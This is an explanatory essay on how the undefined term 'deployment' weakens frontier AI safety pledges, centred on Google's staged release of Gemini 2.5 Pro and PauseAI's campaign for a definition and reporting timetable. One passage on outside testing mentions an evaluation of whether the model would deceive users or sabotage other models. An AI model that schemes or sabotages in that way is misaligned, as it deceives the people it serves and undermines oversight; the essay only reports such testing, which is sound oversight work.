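# What counts as "deployment" in frontier AI safety commitments, and why undefined terms weaken lab pledges

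## What the companies promised, and the stages of a model's release

AI companies have promised to assess the risks of their most capable models before deploying them. It is unclear whether "deploying" means letting their own staff start working with a model, letting a first group of customers try it, or putting it on general sale.

The promises concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. Companies run safety evaluations to test these models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also test how the models behave and how well the safeguards around them work. A test that ends after people have started using a model may still be informative, but it is too late to prevent or delay the release. Governments have therefore asked companies to test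 models before release, mostly through voluntary pledges, though California, New York and the European Union now also have laws.

"Deploy" comes from ordinary software work, where it means putting a program into use. A company puts a model into use in stages, each for a wider group of people, so a commitment to test "before deployment" needs to specify which stage it means. This question seemed minor until 2025, when Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public under the label "experimental" and people began to argue over what the company's commitments required at that point.

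### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first major set of pledges in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains their eight commitments, two of which concern timing. The companies promised to develop a red-teaming regime "for all major public releases of new models within scope". In red-teaming, people attack a model or try to misuse it to find its weaknesses. The companies also promised to publish a report for each new "significant" public release, covering the safety evaluations they had run, the model's main limitations and the results of adversarial tests of its fitness for deployment.

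The trigger here, a public release, is comparatively clear. Use by staff does not count, and on an ordinary reading neither does a trial with a few chosen customers. The drafters left "major" and "significant" undefined, so a free public trial of an unfinished model might or might not count. The word "before" appears in the preamble, which describes a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them. But the numbered commitment on red-teaming does not use the word, and the one on reports sets no deadline. The commitments cover models still inside the company only as property, with signatories promising to protect unreleased weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against hackers and disloyal staff.

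The commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and they named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. A company behind the frontier could therefore release its best model yet without the pledge covering it. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each signatory's own most advanced model, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Apple joined in July 2024.

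Wang and colleagues assessed whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They found no criteria in the commitments for judging this, so they divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and scored the companies on their own public disclosures up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. A zero on an indicator may only mean that a company published nothing about it. The indicators include internal red-teaming, external red-teaming and the reporting of safety evaluations, but none concerns whether the test or report came before the release. The researchers kept to the wording of the pledge, which gave them no dates to score.

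### The Seoul commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* includes Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Samsung, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. More organisations joined later, and in February 2025 the UK government added them to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

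The new pledge set its timing by deployment instead of public release. Under paragraph I of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as kept in the policy archive AGORA, companies assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, "including before deploying that model or system, and, as appropriate, before and during training". The phrase "as appropriate" lets each company judge whether to assess risks before or during training. Deployment is the only named moment without that qualifier, so nearly everything definite in the promise about timing depends on what "deploying" means.

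Paragraph IV covers what companies do when results are bad. They continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below the thresholds of intolerable risk they set beforehand. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The missing definition of deployment probably matters less here, because a company over the threshold must also stop developing the model, regardless of when deployment starts. But a narrow reading of both verbs leaves a gap, because engineers who use a finished model to write the company's software are arguably neither developing nor deploying it.

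Paragraph VII commits the companies to transparency about how they carry out the earlier paragraphs. They may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they should still share fuller details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The paragraph sets no date for any of this. In paragraph VIII, the companies promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks. A company that involves no outsiders can therefore keep this promise by saying so.

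The signatories defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They also defined "home governments", a phrase few people would have misread, as the governments of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. They did not define "deploy", which appears in the opening undertaking and again in the paragraphs on assessment and on thresholds. Each company had to publish its safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework is the company's policy on which risks it tests for and what it does about the results. The signatories set no deadline for publishing the results of testing any particular model.

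The companies wrote that their approaches might change with the science, and they promised to publish any updates with reasons. That clause covers how they meet the commitments, and a company that never stated when deployment begins has no earlier position to update, so the clause offers little support for a charitable reading of the omission.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding", Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Each company agreed to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) "during training and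 deployment". Under the accord, a separate internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* contains most of the accord's wording, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) has a few more phrases. Neither article contains a definition of deployment. The accord also has no penalties and no rule on who chooses the auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

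Unlike a duty to act "before" deployment, a duty to monitor a model "during" training and deployment would hardly need a trigger if deployment immediately followed training. But if deployment means public launch, staff use the finished model for weeks between the two, and a company could leave it unmonitored in that time without breaking its promise as worded. A promise to monitor is also weaker in one respect than a promise to assess first, because a company can monitor a model closely throughout a launch without having agreed to wait for any result. The reports go to the board, and the quoted terms don't require the company to show them to anyone outside.

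### The stages of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts AI systems into six levels of access: fully closed, gradual release, hosted access, access through an API (an interface through which outside software sends requests to a model on the company's servers), downloadable, and fully open. The levels describe how much outsiders can do with a system. They are not meant as a sequence every release follows, and companies skip some and combine others. Still, as a company brings a new model to market, it tends to give more people access and keep less control over how they use it.

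Research and testing come first. The company repeatedly trains, measures and adjusts the model, and only the people developing it use it. Then other employees start using it, programmers to write code and researchers to run experiments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that develops it, and distinguishes this from development, when the system is not yet operational. Solaiman's gradient classifies both stages as "fully closed".

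That line is disputed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects the word "exclusively", because a model on public sale may also do sensitive work inside the company that made it. It proposes defining internally deployed models as those that carry out "privileged tasks", such as AI research, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure. Under a definition based on access, internal deployment begins when staff can log in, whereas a task-based definition delays it until someone gives the model privileged work, perhaps weeks later. Either starting point would surprise a reader who takes "deployed" to mean "launched", although *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal use, found that several legal frameworks already use the word more broadly.

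Selected outside users get access next. Google Cloud distinguishes two such stages for its products. Early access is for a closed group of invited testers, who may have to sign a confidentiality agreement, while an alpha is a somewhat larger test with a limited set of customers and usually lasts six months. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small, chosen group on the developer's own servers, so that the developer can update or withdraw the model with little disruption and any flaw that turns up will have done less harm. A limited release of this kind is awkward to classify because it is partly a test, but the people taking part are also customers using the model.

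A public preview opens the model to anyone, or anyone who pays, while the company still describes it as unfinished. The labels vary, even within one company. For its Gemini models, Google releases "experimental" versions to gather feedback and considers them generally unsuitable for finished products, while developers may build "preview" versions into finished products and normally pay for them. Google Cloud intends its previews for test environments only, unless Google says otherwise, and gives no guarantee of service. Its previews last about six months on average. These labels are promises about reliability and technical support, and neither set of definitions covers whether the company has finished its safety evaluations.

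General availability is the stage at which the company offers a finished, supported product. Google Cloud defines such a product as open to all customers, ready for production use and, where applicable, covered by a service guarantee; the nearest Gemini label is "stable". Some models never reach this stage, so a testing duty triggered by it would miss them, even though it is the most formal step and the easiest to date. In July 2026, Google's list of Gemini models showed Gemini 3 Pro Preview as shut down and included no stable version of that model. If Google's duty to test had applied only at general availability, it would never have applied to Gemini 3 Pro, however many people had used it.

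Some companies also release the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. This step differs from the others because the company cannot reverse it. Weights can also become public by accident. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Other developers publish the weights at launch, so public release and irreversible release happen on the same day.

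The time between stages varies widely. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 over nine months, publishing four sizes from smallest to largest while it studied possible harms. None of the three pledges specifies which of those four release dates would count as the deployment, or whether all of them would.

### Three duties, three clocks

A company may have to test a model, let outsiders test it, or publish the results. Each obligation can have its own deadline, so a company can meet one and miss another. Arguments about late testing often confuse these obligations.

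Testing is the duty most closely tied to the word "before", because a company cannot act on results it does not yet have. But the Seoul signatories promised only to assess risks before deploying and did not say that every test must be finished by then, so a company that ran a first round of tests before launch and the rest afterwards could claim to have kept its promise.

Outside evaluators need access earlier, because they have to set up their tests and report back while the company can still change its plans. In practice they get little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that access before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government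 body that tests advanced models, each had less than a week. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly reports that outsiders have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch, and that developers still decide whether to grant it. Both papers count from release or launch. If deployment instead begins when staff first use the model, much of this access might have come after deployment.

The United States has tried an earlier starting point. The executive order of June 2026 (AGORA, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026) directed officials to design a voluntary scheme giving the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before the developer releases them "to other trusted partners". The period is counted back from that first limited release, not from the public launch. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer who offered three would also comply.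 The administration agreed a framework with the leading companies that August and chose not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said that two of the terms deciding which models are covered, "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk", had no clear definition. Nolan also describes reported limits on employees' access to a model while the government reviews it. It would be unusual for such a framework to cover use by staff at all.

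Publication is the loosest of the three. Companies usually report their results in a model card or system card, a document on how they built and tested a model. The 2023 signatories promised a report for each significant public release, and the Seoul signatories promised transparency in general, but neither group set a deadline. When a report is late, the testing may still have been on time, but outsiders cannot check until the report is published.

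### An invented timetable

Staff at an imaginary company begin using a new model on day 0. Selected customers get it on day 40, a public preview opens on day 60, and general availability follows on day 100. Outside evaluators receive the model on day 30. All safety tests, including theirs, end on day 50, and the company publishes its report on day 90. In this example, each duty falls due on the day of deployment.

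| If deployment means | Due date | Outside access (day 30) | Tests complete (day 50) | Report published (day 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use by staff | Day 0 | 30 days late | 50 days late | 90 days late |
| First selected customers | Day 40 | 10 days early | 10 days late | 50 days late |
| Public preview | Day 60 | 30 days early | 10 days early | 30 days late |
| General availability | Day 100 | 70 days early | 50 days early | 10 days early |

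The company's actions and their dates are the same in every row, but its tests range from 50 days late to 50 days early, depending on which stage counts as deployment. A spokesman who said on day 60 that the company had tested the model before deploying it, and meant the preview, would be telling the truth. A critic who took deployment to mean access for the first customers could correctly deny it, even while agreeing with the spokesman on every date in the table.

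If deployment begins when selected customers get the model, the company met its duty to give evaluators access beforehand, but not its duty to finish testing first. The evaluators got access ten days before the first customer, but they were still examining the model for ten days after customers began using it. The American order's 30-day window, counted back from the first customer's access, would have opened on day 10.

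The last column depends on a rule that the report must be published by the day of deployment. None of the three pledges contains this rule, and without it a report published on day 90 or day 300 is not late under any definition. If the rule applies and the preview is the trigger, members of the public use the model for 30 days before they can read its test results.

The number of days is a crude measure of risk. A dozen engineers using an untested model for fifty days may well be safer than a thousand customers using it for ten, but it could be more dangerous if the engineers have given the model unrestricted access to the company's servers.

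## Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

In the spring of 2025, Google took Gemini 2.5 Pro from first public access to general availability in exactly twelve weeks. The company called the model "experimental", then "preview", then "stable", and published the model's first safety report partway through that period. Few of the dates are disputed. Critics measured the report's delay from the day the public got access to the model, while Google's position was that an experimental release did not yet require a report.

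### Twelve weeks, three labels

Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. The announcement, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), described it as the company's most intelligent model, ahead on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Anyone could use it for free in AI Studio, Google's website for developers, and subscribers to the paid Gemini Advanced plan could select it in the Gemini app. Kavukcuoglu promised prices within weeks for customers who wanted to run it at scale in finished products. The announcement did not mention safety tests, and Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, pointed out days later that the word "safety" did not appear in it.

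Google widened access quickly. By 28 March, it was offering the model to customers of Workspace, its office software (Google, 2025). On 29 March, it opened the model to everyone using the free Gemini app to get it "into more people's hands asap", according to a company post quoted in Android Authority's *Google is now letting free users try out Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025). TIME later put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

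Google followed with a paid "public preview" on 4 April. Developers on the free service could send the model 25 requests a day. Paying developers could now send up to 2,000 a minute with no daily limit, enough to run a finished product with many users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025). They were paying for higher limits on the same model. The programmer Simon Willison noted that it was still available free under its earlier, experimental name.

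Google released newer preview versions in early May and early June, and declared the model generally available on 17 June. In the announcement, *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*, Gemini's head of product, Tulsee Doshi (2025), wrote that Snap and other companies had already been using the latest versions "in-production" for several weeks. The same day, Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) told developers in *Gemini 2.5* that the stable model was identical to the June preview. General availability therefore mostly changed the label on a model that companies had already built into their products.

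### The reports and their dates

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the first public release. *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the activist group PauseAI, also dates the start of the preview to 16 April. This errs in Google's favor, since the paid preview had opened 12 days earlier.

The model card is eight pages long, including the cover, as TIME reported, though Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six. Little more than two pages concern safety. They contain five automated scores, all relative to the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, on matters such as how often the model broke Google's content rules and how politely it refused requests. The main safety limitations Google listed were that the model refused too much and could sound "preachy".

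The card also mentioned tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework but gave no results, only a promise that a report on dangerous capabilities was coming soon. It did not mention any testers outside the company. Although the card had "Preview" in its title, its benchmark scores came from the version Google had released as experimental in March, so Google was evidently able to write a model card for an experimental model.

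On 28 April, 34 days after releasing the model to users, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included the missing results. It updated the card again on 9 May to cover a newer version of the model. Google renamed the March model from "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)" in a footnote to that edition, also titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The longer card reported that the model had not reached any of Google's "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. But it had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, and said it would test more often and speed up its safeguards.

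Google's full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), came out on 17 June, the day the model became generally available. The table shows how early or late each document was, assuming a report was due on the day of deployment.

| If deployment means | Short card (16 April) | Longer card (28 April) | Technical report (17 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public access, 25 March | 22 days late | 34 days late | 84 days late |
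| Access for all free users, 29 March | 18 days late | 30 days late | 80 days late |
| Paid preview, 4 April | 12 days late | 24 days late | 74 days late |
| General availability, 17 June | 62 days early | 50 days early | On the day |

Google's own position is hard to place in the table. It promised a card at "production launch". If that meant general availability, the company was two months early. But paying customers could run finished products on the model from 4 April, and if that counts as production launch, even the short card was late.

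### Google's explanations

Google gave its first explanation on 2 April, to the magazine Fortune. A spokesperson wrote that the model had been through "pre-release testing", including development evaluations and "assurance evaluations", which are checks by staff outside the team that built it. A report was "forthcoming", according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

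A day later Doshi gave the news site TechCrunch a different reason. According to TIME, she said Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental. She said Google released such models in a limited way to gather feedback and improve them, and would publish a card at the production launch. She added that the safety tests had already been run.

This explanation is partly reasonable. A company that expects to replace a model within weeks may not want to write a long report on it, and Google did replace the March version in May and again in June. The word "limited" is harder to defend. Google had capped how much each free user could do with the model, but since 29 March it had not restricted who could use it. Doshi was also speaking the day before the company began selling access at 2,000 requests a minute. If the tests were finished, as she said, Google could have published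 a short report despite the planned changes to the model.

After the short card came out, Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". It also said it would publish only one full technical report per model family, when the final version became available.

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, was the most specific critic at the time. He had already argued to Nolan and Kahn that a company unable to meet its most basic transparency promises was releasing models too quickly. He called the 16 April card "meager" and offered two possible explanations. Either Google had not finished testing before the release, and perhaps still had not, or it had finished but had a new policy of withholding the results until the model reached all users. He also worried about the promise of one report per model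 family, since a version adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave quite differently from the original model.

Bankston's second explanation needs some adjustment, because all Gemini app users had been able to use the model since March. It holds only if Google was waiting for formal general availability, and the company published the dangerous-capability results well before then.

### Whether the tests came first

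His first explanation is harder to dismiss. The Frontier Safety Framework tests matter most here because they concern catastrophic misuse, and Google's statements about when it ran them are hard to reconcile.

The statement of 2 April did not mention the framework tests. In the model card of 16 April, Google listed them under an introduction saying that a range of evaluations had taken place "prior to release". The 9 May edition drops those three words from the equivalent sentence and moves the framework tests to their own section. This may just be editing, but neither edition gives dates for the tests.

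The new section also describes a way of clearing a model for release without testing it first. Google sets each early-warning threshold well below the corresponding critical level, so if a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that any model it builds before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level. Google wrote that Gemini 2.0's results had therefore made it confident that the next generation would probably stay below the critical levels.

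The prediction turned out to be correct. But if Google relied on it in March, it released the model based on tests of an earlier one, and may have learned only afterwards that the new model had set off the cyber warning. Google has never said whether the warning came before or after the release. Bankston's suspicion could still be right about these tests, but there is no good evidence that it applies to the ordinary safety checks, which Google consistently said it had run before release.

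### The outside testers

Nolan and Kahn asked Google in April whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had evaluated the model, as the British institute had with earlier Gemini models. The spokesperson's reply did not address the question. The short card did not address it either, and the longer one mentioned only unnamed "third party external testers".

The June technical report has a section on outside testing. Independent groups tested the model through AI Studio for "a number of weeks". They could turn off its safety filters, chose their own methods and received payment. One group examined whether the model would deceive its users or sabotage other models, and concluded that it was about as capable of scheming as other models the group had evaluated. Google said the groups included civil society and commercial organisations, but it named none of them and did not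 mention governments.

Google finally answered in August, when TIME was preparing an article on British parliamentarians' open letter about the case. The company named the UK AI Security Institute and three other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

The groups in the technical report tested the 6 May preview, which was six weeks newer than the version the public first used. Google acknowledged in the report that the groups had not tested the final model. They therefore tested a later version than the one Google had deployed, if deployment means first public access. If it means general availability, the testing came before deployment but did not cover the last round of changes.

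The spokesperson told TIME that models undergo checks by the institute and others "as part of our development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The institute received the model after its release, so the statement is accurate only if development continued while the public was using the model. The label "experimental" implies that it did, but many readers of the statement would have assumed that development ended before release.

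### The charges, clause by clause

PauseAI based its case on two paragraphs of the Seoul commitments. Journalists relied more on the 2023 White House pledge, and Nolan and Kahn also cited a G7 code of conduct with a similar promise of public reporting.

Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments requires an assessment before deployment. PauseAI argued that Google had violated the "spirit" of this paragraph by publishing its first report weeks after release and leaving outside testing out of it. The text supports neither complaint, as PauseAI more or less conceded by writing "spirit". The paragraph does not mention publishing the assessment, and companies need consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to them.

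A stronger charge under paragraph I would be that Google had not finished its dangerous-capability tests by 25 March. Even if this were proved, Google could answer that predicting a model's risks from its predecessor's results is a form of assessment, and the pledge does not rule this out. If deployment meant general availability, the charge would fail anyway, because the results had been public for seven weeks by then.

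**Seoul, paragraph VIII (explaining outsiders' role).** PauseAI called Google's conduct an explicit violation because Google had not stated whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked. This charge is much stronger, since governments come first in the paragraph's list of outsiders and Google left a direct question about them unanswered from April to August. The longer card and the technical report explained some outside involvement, however, and Google could say that the paragraph sets no deadline and asks about its general practice, not each model.

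Even if "deployment" means general availability, Google answered more than two months afterward, so the definition does not help it here. "Explicit" is probably too strong a word, since the clause sets no date. Still, it is hard to see how Google was keeping a promise to explain during the months when it would not. Its statement to TIME ended the breach but does not change the fact that it happened.

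**Seoul, paragraph VII (sharing details with home governments).** Google's home government is the US government, although Google DeepMind is based in London. The testers Google named to TIME included no US agency. That does not establish a breach, because a company can share information with a government without giving it the model to test.

In the White House pledge, Google promised a report for each significant public release. Within days of the model's release, Transformer accused Google of breaking this pledge, citing the benchmark results Google had promoted as evidence that the model was powerful enough to be covered. Of all the charges, this one depends least on how deployment is defined, because the public could use the model on 25 March, whatever Google called it.

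The 16 April card had neither the dangerous-capability results nor the adversarial test results that the pledge called for, and Google stated in it that its scores excluded red teaming. On the most generous count, the first report that came close to what Google had promised appeared 34 days after release. The pledge set no deadline, so Google's remaining defence is that a late report still counts. But a promise to report on each release is of little use if the report can arrive after the company has started work on the next version.

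So Google's denial is reasonably convincing on the charge under paragraph I, but weak on the report Google had promised for public releases and on its silence about governments. Calling the model "experimental" doesn't help Google much on either of those two points.

### Gemini 2.0 Pro

The "experimental" label mattered more for the previous model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite but none for Gemini 2.0 Pro. A footnote reads, "Gemini 2.0 Pro was released as an experimental model only."

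This follows from the rule Doshi described, because Google never gave the model a production launch. Willison noted on 4 April 2025 that Google was retiring Gemini 2.0 Pro in favour of 2.5. Outside groups had tested the older model, and some test results for it later appeared as comparisons in the longer card for its successor, but by then Google was already replacing it.

Google has since published a model card for at least one model that never left preview, Gemini 3 Pro, so it no longer seems to always wait for a production launch. But Google DeepMind's page, which has a list running to November 2026, still includes the footnote about Gemini 2.0 Pro.

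## The campaign for a definition and a publication timetable

PauseAI, the activist group behind the charges against Google, held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June 2025, as Loubser reported in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*. PauseAI called the protest its biggest yet. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Loubser that the company would keep adapting its testing and reporting to rapid changes in the technology, but gave no dates.

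PauseAI changed its demands while planning the protest. An early sign-up page, *DeepMind Protest*, listed only one demand, that DeepMind commit to external red-teaming before releasing its models. On another version of the page, PauseAI overstated Google's Seoul pledge by writing that the company had promised to test its models with independent evaluators before release.

The final page, PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest*, corrects this and demands that Google define "deployment", publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name who tested each model and on what dates. None of these demands would require Google to allow outside testing. PauseAI had dropped its demand for testing and asked for disclosure instead, perhaps because disclosure was easier to tie to what Google had signed.

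### The open letter

On 29 August, PauseAI UK, the group's British branch, put the same three demands to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, in its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). Sixty parliamentarians had signed the letter by then, and it now has 63 signatures and the support of four civil society organisations. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their MPs asking them to sign.

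The 63 signatories come from more than ten parties and include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. But only 14 signed as members of the House of Commons. Another 22 sit in the House of Lords, two of them as bishops, and the remaining 27 signed as members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

The signatories appealed to a voluntary promise because they had little to threaten Google with. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. But by February 2025, according to TIME, the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI while it sought closer alignment with the Trump administration.

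### Counting public access as deployment

The campaign's first demand was that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can access it. Google would then have to do everything it promises to do "before deploying" by the first day of public access, even if it called the release experimental. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that day was 25 March 2025.

Outsiders could check this date themselves, since they can see when a model becomes available. They would also need the dates of Google's tests to tell whether the company had finished them by then.

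People at Google DeepMind had used a similar definition before. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) defined deployment as making a model available for use, for example by building it into a product or offering it to developers through an API. Ten of the paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. The paper doesn't bind the company, but it makes it harder to argue that people in the field understood "deployment" to mean only releasing a finished product.

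Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared experimental releases to a carmaker asking the public for feedback when the brakes fail. The comparison is harsh on Google, which said it had run its safety tests first. It is a better criticism of the idea that a release can be safe enough for everyone to use but too experimental for a safety report.

The phrase "publicly accessible" would need to be defined too. It clearly covers a free website, and probably a subscription that anyone can buy. A service that admits a few thousand people a week from a waiting list is harder to classify.

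The larger gap is the period before public access. The demand doesn't rule out defining deployment as starting earlier, but a company that adopted it as its whole definition could let selected customers or its own engineers use a model for months before any duty applied. Some people working on AI safety objected to the letter because they thought most of the risk came from use inside the companies, which made a public launch a bad time to ask for information about a model's capabilities.

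The letter's defenders replied that Google had made promises about external deployment, and that those promises gave campaigners their leverage. This was a sensible tactic, but the defenders conceded more than they had to. The Seoul commitments do not limit "deploying" to external use, so they could have argued that the promise already covered use by Google's own staff.

### A timetable for reports

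The timetable is probably the easiest demand to meet. Google would announce a rule, such as publication on the day of release or within 30 days, and anyone could check whether the company followed it. The signatories did not say how long the interval should be or what event should start it, so a company that promised its reports within a year would meet the demand.

Some critics of the letter worried that a launch-day deadline would make companies rush their evaluations and push safety staff into setting poor priorities. They preferred a deadline about a month after release. Under that rule, Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been nine days early, and the longer version, which had the dangerous-capability results, would have been three days late.

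Others suggested that a company could choose a different schedule, such as testing its most powerful model every four months, provided it announced the schedule in advance. This would give companies most of the flexibility they want and let outsiders check whether they followed the schedule.

Some of the letter's defenders saw the late report mainly as evidence that Google had tested late, as Bankston had suspected. But the delay alone doesn't establish when the tests ended. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after launching it in February 2025, and told TIME that it had tested the tool rigorously. Google also took 22 days to publish its first Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

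A timetable for reports would not settle what counts as deployment. It also wouldn't guarantee a useful report, since Google could have met a deadline with the short model card it published in April.

### Naming the testers and dating their tests

The third demand was that Google state, for each release, which government agencies and independent groups take part in testing and exactly when. This demand would give outsiders the most to check of the three. They could compare the test dates with the release date and ask the named testers to confirm the company's account. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they would have learned in the spring, instead of in August, that the UK AI Security Institute got access late.

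But a company could satisfy the demand while giving testers very little access. It would not have to disclose how much access they had, what they found or whether it changed anything as a result. The signatories also didn't ask which version of a model each group tested, which matters when a company keeps changing the model up to its launch. As under paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, a company could comply by reporting that it had used no outside testers. PauseAI's original demand for external red-teaming would have ruled this out.

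A company may also have agreed to keep a tester's identity confidential, especially for national security work, and the demand makes no exception for such agreements.

### Why Google, and what PauseAI wants

People in AI safety also objected that PauseAI UK had picked the wrong company. They ranked Google no lower than third among developers for publishing evaluation results, far ahead of Meta and xAI.

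Some evidence supported this. When the letter came out, xAI had not published a safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was concerned about other apparent violations but had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London. The letter's defenders added that Meta and xAI already had bad reputations for safety, while Google had a comparatively good one, and that few people knew Google had fallen short.

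Both are reasonable grounds for choosing a target, and the conduct of other companies doesn't affect whether Google kept its word. It does weaken the letter's claim that Google would be "among the first to abandon" the standards it had helped to set, since Google was hardly alone by August 2025.

PauseAI's own aims go much further than the letter's. On the protest page, the group wrote that its "ultimate goal" is a moratorium on frontier AI development until people can ensure that advanced systems will be safe. PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* specifies that the pause should come through an international agreement, apply only to the most powerful systems, and not leave Britain pausing alone. The letter doesn't mention a pause, so the parliamentarians who signed it endorsed only the narrower demands.

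The campaign soon moved on to broader aims. Miller told TIME that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and called for regulation. In December 2025, several of the MPs who had signed the letter spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed. The following February, PauseAI, Pull the Plug and other grassroots groups organised a march through London, which drew more than 300 people, according to PauseAI (2026). The marchers wanted the chief executives of leading AI companies to publicly support a pause.

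### Google's record after the letter

PauseAI UK's page for the letter includes no reply from Hassabis. On the day of publication, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The statement did not address the definition of deployment or offer a timetable.

Google reported faster on its next major release. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Google released the model "in preview", made it available to everyone in the Gemini app, and published its model card the same day. The card included the dangerous-capability results, which had taken 34 days to appear for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For this release, at least, Google's reporting met the standard that a rule based on public access would have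 set.

That month Google DeepMind also published a longer account, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which describes testing for dangerous capabilities "for the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model". This is more specific than anything Google had said in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a public preview is clearly external. But "for" does not quite mean "before", and Google adds that it carries out parts of its risk assessment both before and after deployment.

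Google was also more open about outside testers, though the information was spread across several documents. Pichai and his co-authors wrote that Google had given "early access" to bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, without saying how early, and had obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) names no outside testers. The longer report describes some of the testers' findings but attributes them to unnamed "third party evaluator(s)", so a reader can't tell which group found what. Google also acknowledged in that report that the outside groups had tested an earlier version of the model, which it considered similar to the final one.

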